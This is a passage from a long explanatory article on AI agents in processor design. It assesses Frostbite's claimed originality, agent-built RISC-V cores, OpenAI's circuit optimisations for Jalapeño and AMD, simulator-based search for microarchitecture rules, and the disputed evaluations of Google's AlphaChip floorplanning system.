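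*inet processor*, an undated sketch of such a machine, bases its argument on the time data takes to cross a chip. Programming languages treat the first element of an array and the ten-thousandth as equally easy to reach, despite this delay. The sketch gives each rewriting unit a position in space and each wire an address, so the program's data has a location from the start. Architect Labs makes nearly the same argument for keeping values in small memories close to the tiles that use them. Proposals for interaction-net hardware had even included sharing large computations with neighbouring cores.

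The choice of interaction nets is therefore weak evidence of invention. An agent that searched the literature for ways to expose parallel work could have found the concept, a working language and most of the argument for using nets in hardware. This doesn't prove that the agents copied the idea or that anyone steered them towards it. Architect Labs acknowledges some of the earlier work in its announcement, which credits Vine and recommends an essay by Tendrils on why nets suit hardware.

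### Earlier machines built on graphs

Engineers had also spent decades on processors that run programs as graphs. The designs closest to Frostbite are dataflow machines, which have no program counter and start each instruction as soon as its inputs arrive. Jack Dennis and colleagues at MIT worked out the principle in the early 1970s. John Gurd, Ian Watson and colleagues at the University of Manchester had a prototype running by 1981.

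In the Manchester machine, each value travelled as a packet with a tag identifying the instruction that would use it. The two values for an addition could arrive at different times, so a special unit stored the first and searched for it when the second arrived. This matching hardware was large and busy. MIT's Monsoon, which Gregory Papadopoulos and David Culler described in 1990, replaced the search with a fixed memory slot for each pair, which held the first value until the second arrived.

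An interaction net avoids the matching problem differently, because a wire connects the two nodes of an active pair and the hardware doesn't need to search for a partner. The graph also changes as the program runs, whereas a dataflow program is a fixed graph through which values flow.

Graph-reduction machines are closer on this last point. They store a functional program as a graph and run it by replacing each function call with its result. The Reduceron, which Matthew Naylor and Colin Runciman built on an FPGA at the University of York, read and wrote several memories at once to process a whole function call in very few cycles. In 2010 they reported an average of 0.55 function calls per clock cycle, whereas an ordinary processor needs many instructions per call. The Reduceron therefore established the main reason for building special hardware, but it ran programs on a single processor rather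 than spreading them over a grid of tiles.

| Machine | What starts a step | How the inputs meet | How work spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester prototype | All inputs have arrived | A unit searches for matching tags | Ready instructions go to any free arithmetic unit |
| Monsoon | All inputs have arrived | In a fixed memory slot | Software assigns blocks of the program to processors |
| Reduceron | A function call is next in line | Wide memories deliver them together | One processor does everything |
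| Frostbite | Two principal ports meet | A wire already connects them | Idle tiles take work from neighbours |

Dataflow machines never displaced ordinary processors. They handled arrays awkwardly, used a lot of hardware to move small packets, and could produce so much parallel work that they ran out of memory. Designers of ordinary processors did borrow the best part of the idea. An out-of-order core is in effect a small dataflow machine that works on a window of a few hundred instructions and still runs existing software. Frostbite has some of the same problems as dataflow machines, particularly with arrays, so their history is a reason for caution as well as a source of ideas.

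### Work stealing as a test of originality

The unrequested work sharing is the company's best evidence of creativity, but the technique is old. Warren Burton and Ronan Sleep described a form of it in 1981, for running functional programs on many processors. In 1994, Robert Blumofe and Charles Leiserson proved how well it performs. For a broad class of programs, the expected running time on P processors is at most

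T₁ / P + c × T∞

where T₁ is the time on one processor, T∞ the length of the critical path and c a constant. A perfect central scheduler has a limit of nearly the same form, so work stealing loses little by letting each processor look after itself.

Blumofe and Leiserson also proved that P processors need at most P times the memory of one. This matters for Frostbite because excess parallel work had filled the memories of dataflow machines. In Blumofe and Leiserson's scheme, a processor finishes its newest task first and idle processors steal the oldest, which keeps the number of half-finished tasks low. If Frostbite's tiles do the same, combining nets with work stealing addresses a weakness of its predecessors. But the proof doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes that an idle processor can steal from any other, chosen at random, whereas a Frostbite tile can steal only from its neighbours.

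Hardware support for work stealing was not new either. In 2007, researchers at Intel proposed Carbon, a multicore design with hardware queues from which idle cores could draw tasks. Work stealing would have been a natural answer to idle tiles for an agent that had read this literature. The agents chose it without being asked, which shows that they could spot a problem and pick a suitable remedy. That is a valuable engineering skill, but they did not invent the remedy.

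There had been no effective way to apply such remedies to interaction nets. *Towards a GPU-based implementation of interaction nets* explored the use of graphics chips in 2014. In *A Simple Parallel Implementation of Interaction Nets in Haskell*, Kahl (2015) wrote that there had been only limited experiments with running nets in parallel and that nobody had released an easily usable system. Kahl attributed the difficulty to single rewrites being so small that it isn't obvious how to distribute them. Kahl's own experiment left the distribution to an existing Haskell runtime system on an ordinary multicore computer. HVM2 later achieved large speed-ups in software, but building a grid of tiles with its own memories and automatic work sharing is a different engineering problem.

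### Recombination or discovery

A sceptic would say that Frostbite recombines existing ideas. Its model of computation dates from 1990 and its scheduling method from 1981, other people had argued for the hardware, and another company had built the language. The agents combined these parts and tuned the result on ten programs. Their training and reading would have included most of the relevant ideas, so their broad knowledge may explain more of the design than their inventiveness does.

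The opposing reading is that earlier work supplied the ideas behind Frostbite but not a complete processor design. Many people had said that interaction nets would suit hardware, and F4 Fund had backed a company to build it, but nobody knew whether a complete machine could beat a conventional core after accounting for the overhead of copying, memory management and traffic between tiles. Finding out required hundreds of detailed decisions that were not in any paper. If the efficiency result holds up, the agents have shown that such a machine can beat a conventional core.

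Human architects also work mostly with existing ideas. Robert Tomasulo designed a method of out-of-order execution for an IBM computer in the 1960s. It became standard in desktop processors only in the 1990s, after other engineers had found good ways to restore program order and chips had enough transistors to support it. Those processors were real advances even though their central idea was 30 years old. If using familiar parts meant that Frostbite was not a discovery, most successful chips would not be discoveries either.

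Judging by the public record, the agents chose a known but largely untested proposal and worked it out in far more detail than anyone had published. They did more than implement a specification, because no person had specified the machine. But the design is little evidence that agents can reach architectures people would not have thought of, since people were already promoting the concept and at least one startup was already pursuing it.

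### What would settle the question

*Design Loops, Design Spaces, and Architectural Claims*, another chapter of Janapa Reddi's MLSysBook, lists what readers need to judge an architectural claim, including the workload, the baseline, the design space, the rule for rejecting candidates and the person responsible for the decision. The design space and the rejection rule matter most for a claim of discovery. The choice of interaction nets was a finding if the agents modelled 30 serious alternatives and interaction nets had the best measured results, but it was closer to a recommendation if they modelled two or three and preferred the one that had been written about most enthusiastically.

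Repeated runs would be better evidence than any argument about a single design. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise that lower limit to 74%. The runs should also use different starting points, language models and mixes of test programs.

If every run ended with interaction nets, the reason might be that the concept is the best answer to the problem, or just that it was prominent in what the models had read. Researchers could test this by removing papers on interaction nets from the agents' reading and blocking web searches for them. The models would still remember something from training, so using nets again would prove little, but success with a different, unfamiliar concept would be strong evidence that agents can do more than select from the literature.

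Two comparisons would show where the gain came from. In the first, researchers would give the agents interaction nets and Vine at the start. If the agents reached the same efficiency just as quickly, the open-ended search for a concept had added little. In the second, the same agents would use the same amount of computing to improve an ordinary in-order core for the same ten programs. A large gain there would mean that much of Frostbite's lead came from tuning that might have improved any architecture.

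Specialists could also check the 37 adopted ideas against earlier papers and patents. A few ideas without precedent would be stronger evidence of originality than all the familiar ones together. Architect Labs could answer part of the question from its existing records. Its worktrees and the agents' logs should show when interaction nets and work sharing first came up, who or what proposed them, and which papers the agents had just read.

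## The case for agents that build and improve what people specify

A chip company can profit from AI agents even if they never invent an architecture. Most design work is turning a specification into a circuit, or making an existing circuit smaller, faster or more power-efficient. The more cautious view of AI chip design is that agents have proved their value on this kind of work, where people have already decided what counts as a correct result.

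An agent can find its own mistakes when it has a correct result to compare against. Verkor's agent designed VerCore using Spike, a software simulator of the RISC-V instruction set, as a reference. If a program gave different answers on Spike and VerCore, the design had a bug. A new instruction set has no such simulator, so somebody has to write one and check whether it is right.

### Building from a specification

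Verkor's agent produced several versions of VerCore in 12 hours, and Krishna and colleagues show the layouts of two. Each is a square 70 micrometres across, so about 200 would fit in one square millimetre. The speed of the design work is more impressive than the processor itself, which scores 3,261 on CoreMark, a small test program for processors. The Celeron SU2300, an Intel chip that Krishna and colleagues date to 2011, scores about the same.

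In their second paper, Krishna and colleagues write that the first agent reasoned poorly about architecture, had a limited understanding of timing and needed a very precise specification. They also report an objection from the industry that the language models may have seen some of the many open-source RISC-V cores in training, which would have made the task easier.

Verkor then gave an improved agent the less familiar job of building VerTQ, an accelerator for the TurboQuant algorithm. TurboQuant compresses the KV cache, the memory where a language model keeps intermediate results for the text it has processed so far. The agent finished in about 80 hours, and Krishna and colleagues credit it with architectural judgement. VerTQ weakens the objection about training data, but it still fits the cautious view because the published algorithm determined what the chip had to compute.

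Agents have also gone beyond simple in-order cores. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) reports a series of cores that ran on a real FPGA board:

| Core | CoreMark per MHz | Clock (MHz) | CoreMark runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction per long cycle | 1.36 | 25 | 34 |
| Five-stage pipeline | 2.87 | 100 | 287 |
| In-order, up to two instructions at once | 3.32 | 100 | 332 |
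| Out-of-order, up to three at once | 5.44 | 100 | 544 |
| Final out-of-order version | 5.61 | 130 | about 730 |

The last core is about 21 times as fast as the first. Roughly a factor of five comes from a faster clock and a factor of four from doing more in each cycle. It uses 30,344 lookup tables, about 70 times as many as Verkor's floating-point adder. Comparing it with human designs is harder because their published results use a faster grade of FPGA and different memory and compiler settings.

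In an earlier Architect Labs project, an accelerator called Redwood that the company presented in August 2026, two human architects worked with agents that implemented the architecture in under two weeks. The design ran on an FPGA at 250 MHz. The company also projects gains over Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running AI models in robots and similar devices. The Jetson is on sale and its performance can be measured, but the projections for Redwood depend on assumptions about a manufactured version. For instance, a version running at 1 GHz would be four times as fast as the FPGA only if its memory could also deliver data four times as fast.

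### OpenAI's test on two small cores

On 18 November 2026, the day Architect Labs announced Frostbite, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. Part of it tests how well the company's models design processors, using two open-source RISC-V cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one kind of task, the model edits the existing RTL to raise the core's throughput. In the other, it designs the core itself from only a written specification and a template for the connections.

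*OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, explains the scoring. A design gets zero if it fails the functional checks or takes up more than 16 times the area of the original core. Otherwise, the score combines instructions per cycle on hidden programs with a clock rate estimated by Yosys, an open-source synthesis program.

OpenAI scored 9,881 runs. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on the editing task for both cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, when each run could use about 112,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Its average on PicoRV32 was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra. All five models did better when they designed from the specification than when they edited existing code. On the design task, GPT-6.2 Astra's normalised scores averaged over 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex.

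These scores need some caution because, as OpenAI points out, a model working from the specification can leave out features of the original, such as performance counters or some extra instructions. PicoRV32 is also easy to beat on speed. Its designers wanted it small, and it takes about four cycles for a typical instruction. A textbook pipeline that finishes nearly one instruction per cycle would be almost four times as fast at the same clock rate, and an area limit of 16 times the original leaves plenty of room for it. The test shows that models can build a sound conventional core without a circuit to start from, but it gives little evidence of how they would do against a core that engineers had tuned for speed.

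### Taking a cycle out of a multiplier

Improving a finished circuit is harder to do with textbook methods. OpenAI's main example comes from Jalapeño, the chip it developed for running language models. A model redesigned one of the chip's multipliers so that its logic took up about 15% less area and it delivered its result in one clock cycle instead of two. This combination is unusual because a faster circuit normally needs more gates.

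OpenAI has not published the gates of the old and new circuits, as 雷峰网 notes, so outsiders can't tell exactly what changed. A simplified multiplier for two 8-bit whole numbers shows how such a change can work:

1. A grid of 64 gates multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other. This gives eight rows of bits, like the rows in long multiplication on paper.
2. A tree of small adders reduces the eight rows to two. It is fast because no carry has to travel along a row.
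3. An ordinary adder sums the last two rows into a 16-bit product.

Suppose the clock ticks once per nanosecond, steps 1 and 2 together take 0.6 nanoseconds, and step 3 takes 0.5. The total of 1.1 nanoseconds is too long for one cycle, so the engineer puts registers after step 2 to hold the two rows until the next tick. The multiplication then takes two cycles. Two rows of 16 bits need 32 one-bit registers.

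Suppose a model replaces the final adder with a faster one that takes 0.35 nanoseconds. The total falls to 0.95 nanoseconds, so the whole multiplication fits into one cycle and the registers in the middle are no longer needed. If the original circuit has an area of 640 units and each register takes 6, removing the registers saves 192 units. If the faster adder is 96 units larger, the circuit is still 96 units smaller overall, a 15% reduction. An engineer who looked only at the adder would have rejected the change because it makes the adder larger.

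Synthesis tools seldom find such a solution by themselves. They simplify the logic between registers, but the RTL largely determines where the registers are and which operations share hardware. A model that edits the RTL can change both. It then has to make sure the surrounding circuits still work when a result arrives one cycle earlier.

The matrix units offer a similar choice. They spend much of their time on dot products, which multiply pairs of numbers and add up the results. 雷峰网 uses the example of 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers. Adding the 16 products one after another takes a chain of 15 additions. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, takes the same 15 adders but only four layers. The position of the registers then determines how many bits the circuit has to store:

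| Position of the registers | Values to store | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 16 products of 16 bits | 256 |
| After the first layer | 8 sums of 17 bits | 136 |
| After the second layer | 4 sums of 18 bits | 72 |
| After the third layer | 2 sums of 19 bits | 38 |

Moving the registers from before the first layer to after the second removes 72% of the storage, as long as the multiplication and two additions fit into one cycle. The choice needs more care with floating-point numbers, because each sum may need rounding and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the answer.

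### From single circuits to whole chips

OpenAI estimates that all such changes together reduced the logic area of Jalapeño's vector units by about 13% and of its matrix units by about 10%. Another change made an adder about 15% smaller while keeping its delay at two cycles. According to 凤凰网, tests on the manufactured chip have confirmed the improvements.

That makes the evidence firmer than anything available for VerCore or Frostbite. A working chip proves that the new circuits work, but it can't prove that they are 13% smaller than the old ones, because nobody manufactured the old ones. The area figures come from comparing designs after synthesis, and they cover logic gates but not memories or the space that wires need. If the vector and matrix logic took up 30% of the chip, savings of 10 to 13% there would shrink the whole chip by 3 to 4%.

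OpenAI began this work in early 2025 with a model that is now long out of date. 凤凰网 reports that it was GPT-4o, while 雷峰网 reports that it was o3-mini. In either case, models from before 2026 could already produce useful circuit changes.

According to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Business Insider that the model received components engineers had already optimised and used large amounts of computing to search for better parameter combinations. This saved significant chip area and took weeks off the schedule.

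It is less clear how much AI shortened the project as a whole. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring. Both are fast for a first chip, but the 16 months include the time people spent deciding what to build, and the nine months may leave most of that out.

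The circuit changes also explain only a small part of Jalapeño's performance. In OpenAI's tests on three public language models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as the Nvidia systems it was compared with. These figures use each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, although it drew no more than 550 in the tests. Making the arithmetic units a tenth smaller can't produce a lead that large. OpenAI attributes the lead to designing the chip, memory, network and software together around language models, and to keeping data close to where the chip uses it.

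AMD's designs were a harder test because its engineers had refined them for years. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship graphics processor and improved their power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI estimates that this equals about a year of normal progress, made in under five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent to manufacturing and has added others to the files for later versions. AMD also verified gains of less than 10% on blocks of its next flagship CPU.

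The 14% is the best result, not the average, and the public figures don't break it down by power, speed and area. It also doesn't apply to the whole chip. If a block uses a tenth of a chip's power, cutting the block's power by 14% saves 1.4% overall. The comparison with a year's progress is an estimate, since no human team spent that year on the same blocks. AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes is better evidence than these percentages. A mistake in a flagship chip would cost AMD far more than a slightly larger block, so its engineers had good reason to check the changes carefully before accepting them.

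Google reported a smaller step of the same kind in May 2025. Its system AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each result automatically and builds on the best ones. Google applied it to an already highly optimised arithmetic circuit in its AI chip, the TPU. AlphaEvolve found a rewrite that removed unnecessary bits, the TPU's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google planned to use the change in a coming chip. However, Google's researchers acknowledged that synthesis tools had independently found the same saving later in the design process. The final circuit may therefore have gained very little, and the example mainly shows that a model can make a correct change to production RTL. OpenAI's multiplier is stronger evidence that a model can improve the final circuit, because synthesis tools don't normally change the number of cycles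 an operation takes.

### Searching for better rules in a simulator

Companies can choose which of their results to publish. Blasberg, Kypriotis and Skarlatos (2026), in *Agentic Architect*, applied a method like AlphaEvolve's to three parts of an out-of-order core and reported where it failed as well as where it worked. Each part makes a guess that affects how long the core has to wait:

- Cache replacement decides which data to remove when a cache is full.
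- Prefetching loads data into the cache before the program asks for it.
- Branch prediction guesses which way a program will go at a decision, so that the core can continue before it knows the answer.

A person supplies a starting design, a prompt, a set of programs to tune it on and a scoring formula. A language model then edits the design, a simulator runs it on the tuning programs, and the best versions become the basis for further edits. The researchers repeated this 100 times per search. One search with their main model, Claude Opus 4.6, cost $65.

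The scoring formula matters because a careless one rewards the wrong thing. For cache replacement, the researchers used

score = instructions per cycle × 10,000 − cache misses / 1,000

where a miss means that the core had to fetch the data from the much slower main memory. The first term rewards speed, and the second ties that speed to better decisions about the cache. Counting wrong guesses alone would have misled the branch search: on one program, a 3.5-fold reduction in wrong guesses brought no extra speed, because the program was waiting for something else.

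After the search, Blasberg and colleagues ran the best designs on 11 standard programs. The speed-ups below are relative to a simple method or to no prefetching.

| Part | Starting design | After the search | Gain over starting design | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache replacement | 1.056 | 1.062 | 0.6% | 168 KB to 783 KB |
| Branch prediction | 1.085 | 1.100 | 1.4% | 64 KB to 128 KB |
| Prefetching | 1.59 | 1.76 | 11% | 3 KB to 87 KB |

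The paper gives the gain in prefetching as 17%, which is the difference between the two speed-ups (1.76 − 1.59). The core became about 11% faster, because 1.76 / 1.59 ≈ 1.11.

Prefetching is still the clear success. The model turned a simple design into six cooperating predictors, with a circuit that checks them every 256 memory accesses and switches off those performing badly. The model tuned this design on only three programs, yet the speed-up was 1.77 on the other eight, slightly more than the 1.74 on those three. The design also uses less storage than the 103 KB needed by Berti, a published prefetcher.

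The other two parts are less convincing. The new cache rules made the five programs used for tuning 13% faster than the simple method did, but the remaining six only 0.4% faster. For branch prediction, the gains were 2.3% and 0.1%, and nearly all the benefit came from one program, which plays the board game Go.

Storage is an even bigger problem for the cache rules, which need 615 KB more than the starting design to manage a 2 MB cache. An engineer could use the same memory to make the cache 30% larger, which might well give more than the rules' 0.6% gain. The score did not include storage, so designs were not penalised for using more of it. All three gains come from a simulator, so they could also shrink in a physical layout.

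### Why a small gain can be worth more than a large one

The projects differ so much in what people supplied, and in how anyone knows the result, that their percentages can't be ranked directly.

| Project | Stage | Human input | Gain | Baseline | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | Specification to layout | A 219-word brief | None reported; CoreMark 3,261 | Roughly a 2011 Celeron | Layout for a research process |
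| Redwood | Architecture to working RTL | Two architects | Projected | Jetson Orin Nano | FPGA for function, projection for the gain |
| OpenAI's specification test | Specification to RTL | A written specification and a template | Scores above 0.7 | PicoRV32 and Ibex | Simulation and an estimated clock rate |
| Jalapeño | RTL | Optimised circuits | 10 to 13% less logic area | The engineers' versions | Silicon for function, synthesis for area |
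| AMD GPU blocks | RTL | Circuits refined for years | Up to 14% in PPA | AMD's own designs | Design tools; some changes sent to manufacturing |
| AlphaEvolve | RTL | An optimised TPU circuit | A few bits removed | Google's own design | Designers' checks |
| Agentic Architect | Microarchitecture | Starting designs, scores, programs, prompts | 0.6 to 11% in speed | The starting designs | Simulation |

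These gains look much smaller than Frostbite's 4.59 times, but a company can benefit from them sooner. AMD can sell a slightly better graphics chip to existing customers, who run the same software on it as before. If a block that takes up a fifth of a chip becomes 10% smaller, the chip shrinks by 2% and each wafer yields about 2% more chips. A company that spends $1 billion a year on wafers for that product saves about $20 million a year, starting with the next version. A new architecture saves nothing until somebody has manufactured it, written software for it and persuaded customers to switch.

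A gain on a tuned design is also harder to achieve. Late in the life of a flagship design, as 雷峰网 points out, engineers have to work hard for even 1 or 2%. They have already taken the easy savings, so if a model finds another 10%, it has found what capable people with good tools missed. On a new design, a large gain may partly reflect a weak competitor or an easy choice of test programs. AMD's engineers chose their own baseline and had every reason to make it as good as they could.

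### Whether refinement can leave its starting point

Those who favour more freedom reply that refinement can only polish the design it starts from. *Agentic Architect* contains good evidence for this. Blasberg and colleagues repeated the cache search from a weaker starting design, SHiP, which had a speed-up of 1.049. After 100 rounds of changes, its best version reached 1.053, still below the 1.056 that the stronger design, Mockingjay, had before any changes. The researchers conclude that people still need to choose the starting point, the goal and the test programs.

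A search that keeps only improvements would also struggle to get from a conventional core to a machine like Frostbite. Without its program counter, the core runs nothing until the compiler, instruction set and memory have also changed, so each step would look like a failure. The limit was stricter in the AMD project, because OpenAI's models used Synopsys tools to check that every rewrite preserved the block's behaviour. That check made the changes safe enough to manufacture, but it also meant no rewrite could show that the chip would be better without the block.

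The limit is not absolute. In the branch-prediction search, the model began with one published method and ended with a combination of two others that were in neither the starting design nor the prompt, although it had probably read about them in training. Prompts that described only the problem worked slightly better than prompts that listed known techniques. In the cache search, the detailed prompts led the model to write such complicated rules that 61% of its attempts ran out of time. This supports Architect Labs' argument that people can hinder an agent by telling it too much.

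OpenAI's test on the two RISC-V cores suggests the same thing, since all five models scored higher when they did not have to work around an existing circuit. But the models were free to choose only the microarchitecture. They still had the RISC-V manual to specify which instructions to support and functional checks to show whether a design was correct. Frostbite's agents had more freedom, but once they had chosen interaction nets, they too worked by refinement.

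## The sceptics' case and the dispute over AI floorplanning

AMD could check OpenAI's circuit changes against its own designs. Outsiders can rarely make this kind of comparison, so they have to trust a company's choice of baseline. Sceptics think this choice explains much of the progress companies report in AI chip design. Their best-documented example is floorplanning, the placement of a chip's blocks. In 2020 Google announced that a learning system could do this as well as its engineers, and specialists still disagree about whether the system was better than older software.

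### How Google's system places blocks

The system, which Google later named AlphaChip, is a reinforcement learning program, not a language model. It tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher next time. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) first described it.

The system starts from a netlist, a graph whose nodes are the parts of a circuit and whose edges are the connections between them. The large parts, called macros, are mostly blocks of memory. The small ones are logic gates, and there can be millions of them, so other software first groups the gates into a few thousand clusters. AlphaChip then works on an empty grid:

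1. It sorts the macros by size and starts with the largest, so that the big ones don't run out of room.
2. A neural network takes in the graph, the layout so far and the next macro. It rules out grid cells that are already too full and picks one of the others.
3. Once all the macros are on the grid, a simpler method places the clusters of gates. It treats connections as springs that pull parts together, and it pushes overlapping parts away from each other.
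4. The software scores the finished layout, and the training process adjusts the network.

Ideally the score would be the power, speed and area that professional design tools calculate. Those tools are too slow for that, because the network needs hundreds of thousands of layouts to learn from. AlphaChip therefore uses a quick estimate:

reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

The software estimates the length of a connection by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains its end points. Congestion measures how much of the wiring space is used in the busiest parts of the layout, and density measures how full the fullest parts are. The weights λ and γ determine how much congestion and density count. The 2020 paper treated density as a fixed limit, but the code Google released later includes it in the score.

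### Three blocks on a small grid

Suppose a chip is divided into a four-by-four grid of cells and has three blocks, A, B and C, each of which fills half a cell. One wire connects each pair of blocks, and the border between two neighbouring cells has room for two wires. To keep the arithmetic short, density here means the fullness of the fullest cell, and congestion means the share of the wire room in use at the busiest border. Google's code instead averages over several of the worst places. The total wire length is divided by 24, which is the number of wires (3) multiplied by the sum of the grid's width and height (8).

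| Layout | Wire length | Congestion | Density | Cost if λ = γ = 0.5 | Cost if λ = γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B share a cell, C is beside them | 2/24 = 0.083 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.083 | 0.103 |
| B is beside A, C is above A | 4/24 = 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.177 |
| Each block is in a different corner | 12/24 = 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.510 |

The reward is the negative of the cost. The second layout scores best with weights of 0.5, but the first scores best with weights of 0.01 because its wires are shortest, even though its busiest border has no room left. The weights were unclear in the real case too. Google's paper in Nature gave 0.01 for both congestion and density, the released code used 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density, and Google's engineers later advised outside researchers to use 0.5 for both.

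AlphaChip receives no reward for placing A or B. It receives its only reward, −0.667, after placing C, and training must then determine which of the three choices were good. This is much harder on a real circuit. Ariane, an open-source RISC-V core that both sides of the dispute have used as a test, has 133 macros, so the network makes 132 choices without feedback. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still lists the large number of attempts this requires as a weakness of the method.

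Google's answer was to pre-train the network on earlier chip blocks, so that it could apply some of what it learned about good layouts to new ones. On Ariane, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to get close to what a pre-trained one produced in 6.

Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, can use the same score without any learning. It starts with a complete layout, makes a random change and keeps it if the score improves. At first it also keeps some changes that make the score worse, which helps it escape dead ends, but it accepts fewer of these as it goes on. In the example, moving B from the shared cell to the cell above A produces the second layout, except that B and C are swapped. Annealing can make that improvement in one step, whereas AlphaChip has to build a whole new layout.

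### The first attempts to check the result

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., Nature, June 2021) reported that the method took under six hours to produce floorplans that matched or beat those of human engineers in power, performance and area. The researchers tested it on five blocks of Google's TPU and on Ariane. The TPU blocks were confidential, so nobody outside Google could repeat the main comparison.

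The first challenge came from inside Google. *Stronger Baselines*, a paper by a second group of researchers there, found that a better version of simulated annealing beat AlphaChip. Google declined to publish it, and an internal committee concluded that the paper's experiments did not support its claims.

Google released code for the method in January 2022. A group at the University of California, San Diego, then spent months testing it and reconstructing parts that were available only as finished programs. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, compared it with annealing, with a commercial placement tool from Cadence and with layouts by human experts. After each method had placed the macros, the same commercial software finished the layout. The total length of the wires, in millimetres, on a 45-nanometre research process was:

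| Design | Macros | AlphaChip | Annealing | Cadence | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 133 | 4,894 | 4,014 | 4,057 | 4,681 |
| BlackParrot, a four-core processor | 220 | 36,845 | 30,927 | 23,144 | 25,916 |
| MemPool Group, a many-core design | 324 | 123,330 | 125,682 | 102,907 | 107,598 |

AlphaChip had the longest wires of the four on Ariane and BlackParrot, and the second longest on MemPool, after annealing. But it had the best timing on Ariane. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip on 16 of 17 older public circuits.

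The San Diego researchers also questioned the reward. They took 15 of AlphaChip's better layouts of Ariane and checked whether those with better reward scores also made better chips. When two of these layouts were compared, the one with the better score had shorter wires about 63% of the time but used less power only about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. A system can therefore raise its score without improving the chip.

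Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined the San Diego results with those of Google's second group and concluded that AlphaChip lagged behind human designers, annealing and commercial software. The journal version, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, came out in November 2024 and added several objections to the original comparison:

- The six-hour figure left out the time for pre-training.
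- Google's version of annealing could swap, shift and mirror macros, but it lacked two other useful moves, which the second group added.
- Google gave RePlAce, an academic placement program, a circuit whose gates were already in clusters. RePlAce works best on the individual gates.
- AlphaChip can put macros only at the centres of grid cells, which can spread small macros too far apart.

Markov also accused the original researchers of misconduct, which they deny.

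### Google's reply and Nature's review

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the San Diego group had not run their method, AlphaChip. They said the most serious omission was pre-training, and compared this to testing AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, before it had ever seen a game. The group had also used 26 processes instead of 512 to collect practice layouts, and 8 graphics chips instead of 16. It had tested on 45- and 12-nanometre designs, although AlphaChip was built for 7 nanometres and below, and had stopped training early on at least some of them.

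Goldie and colleagues also complained about a lack of openness. They asked more than ten times for the circuit files behind the 45-nanometre results and never received them. They noted that the article did not disclose that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, or that he was a co-author of *Stronger Baselines*, one of the two studies in the meta-analysis.

Google's best evidence is a blind test from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. If AlphaChip were only as good as the first tool, it would win at least 13 of 17 decided contests about 2.5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the licences for commercial design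 software forbid public comparisons, so Google did not name the tools or publish the layouts, and readers can't tell how well the tools were set up.

Nature reviewed the paper a second time. In September 2023 it told readers in a note that the performance claims were in dispute and that its editors were investigating. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, the expert who had written an approving commentary for the journal retracted it. The investigation ended in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues say a Nature editor told them that little in the paper needed correcting.

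Nature removed the note in September 2024 and published an addendum by the original researchers. According to *AlphaChip (controversy)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, they disclosed in it that they had used position data from commercial design software, which the paper had not mentioned. They also reported results on an additional confidential TPU block. On the same day, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* named the system AlphaChip and announced the release of a pre-trained network.

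Nature let the paper stand, but that decision does not show that AlphaChip beats well-tuned annealing. The journal's reviewers assessed the paper and its data, and outsiders still had no access to the TPU blocks.

### The second test, with pre-training

The release of Google's pre-trained network let the San Diego group answer the main objection. Cheng and colleagues repeated the study, and a peer-reviewed journal accepted the new version in December 2025. This time they started from the pre-trained network as well as from scratch, trained for twice as long and used 256 processes to collect practice layouts. They again used 8 graphics chips, as Google's researchers had recommended in a follow-up paper. They added 7-nanometre tests, including Google's version of Ariane, and improved the annealing method.

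The table gives wire length relative to pre-trained AlphaChip, so numbers below 1 are better. The two Ariane rows use estimated wire length, and the other two use the length of the finished wiring.

| Design | Macros | AlphaChip from scratch | AlphaChip pre-trained | Annealing | Cadence | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Ariane, 7 nm | 133 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Four copies of Ariane, 7 nm | 532 | Failed | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
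| BlackParrot, 7 nm research model | 220 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| MemPool Group, 12 nm | 324 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

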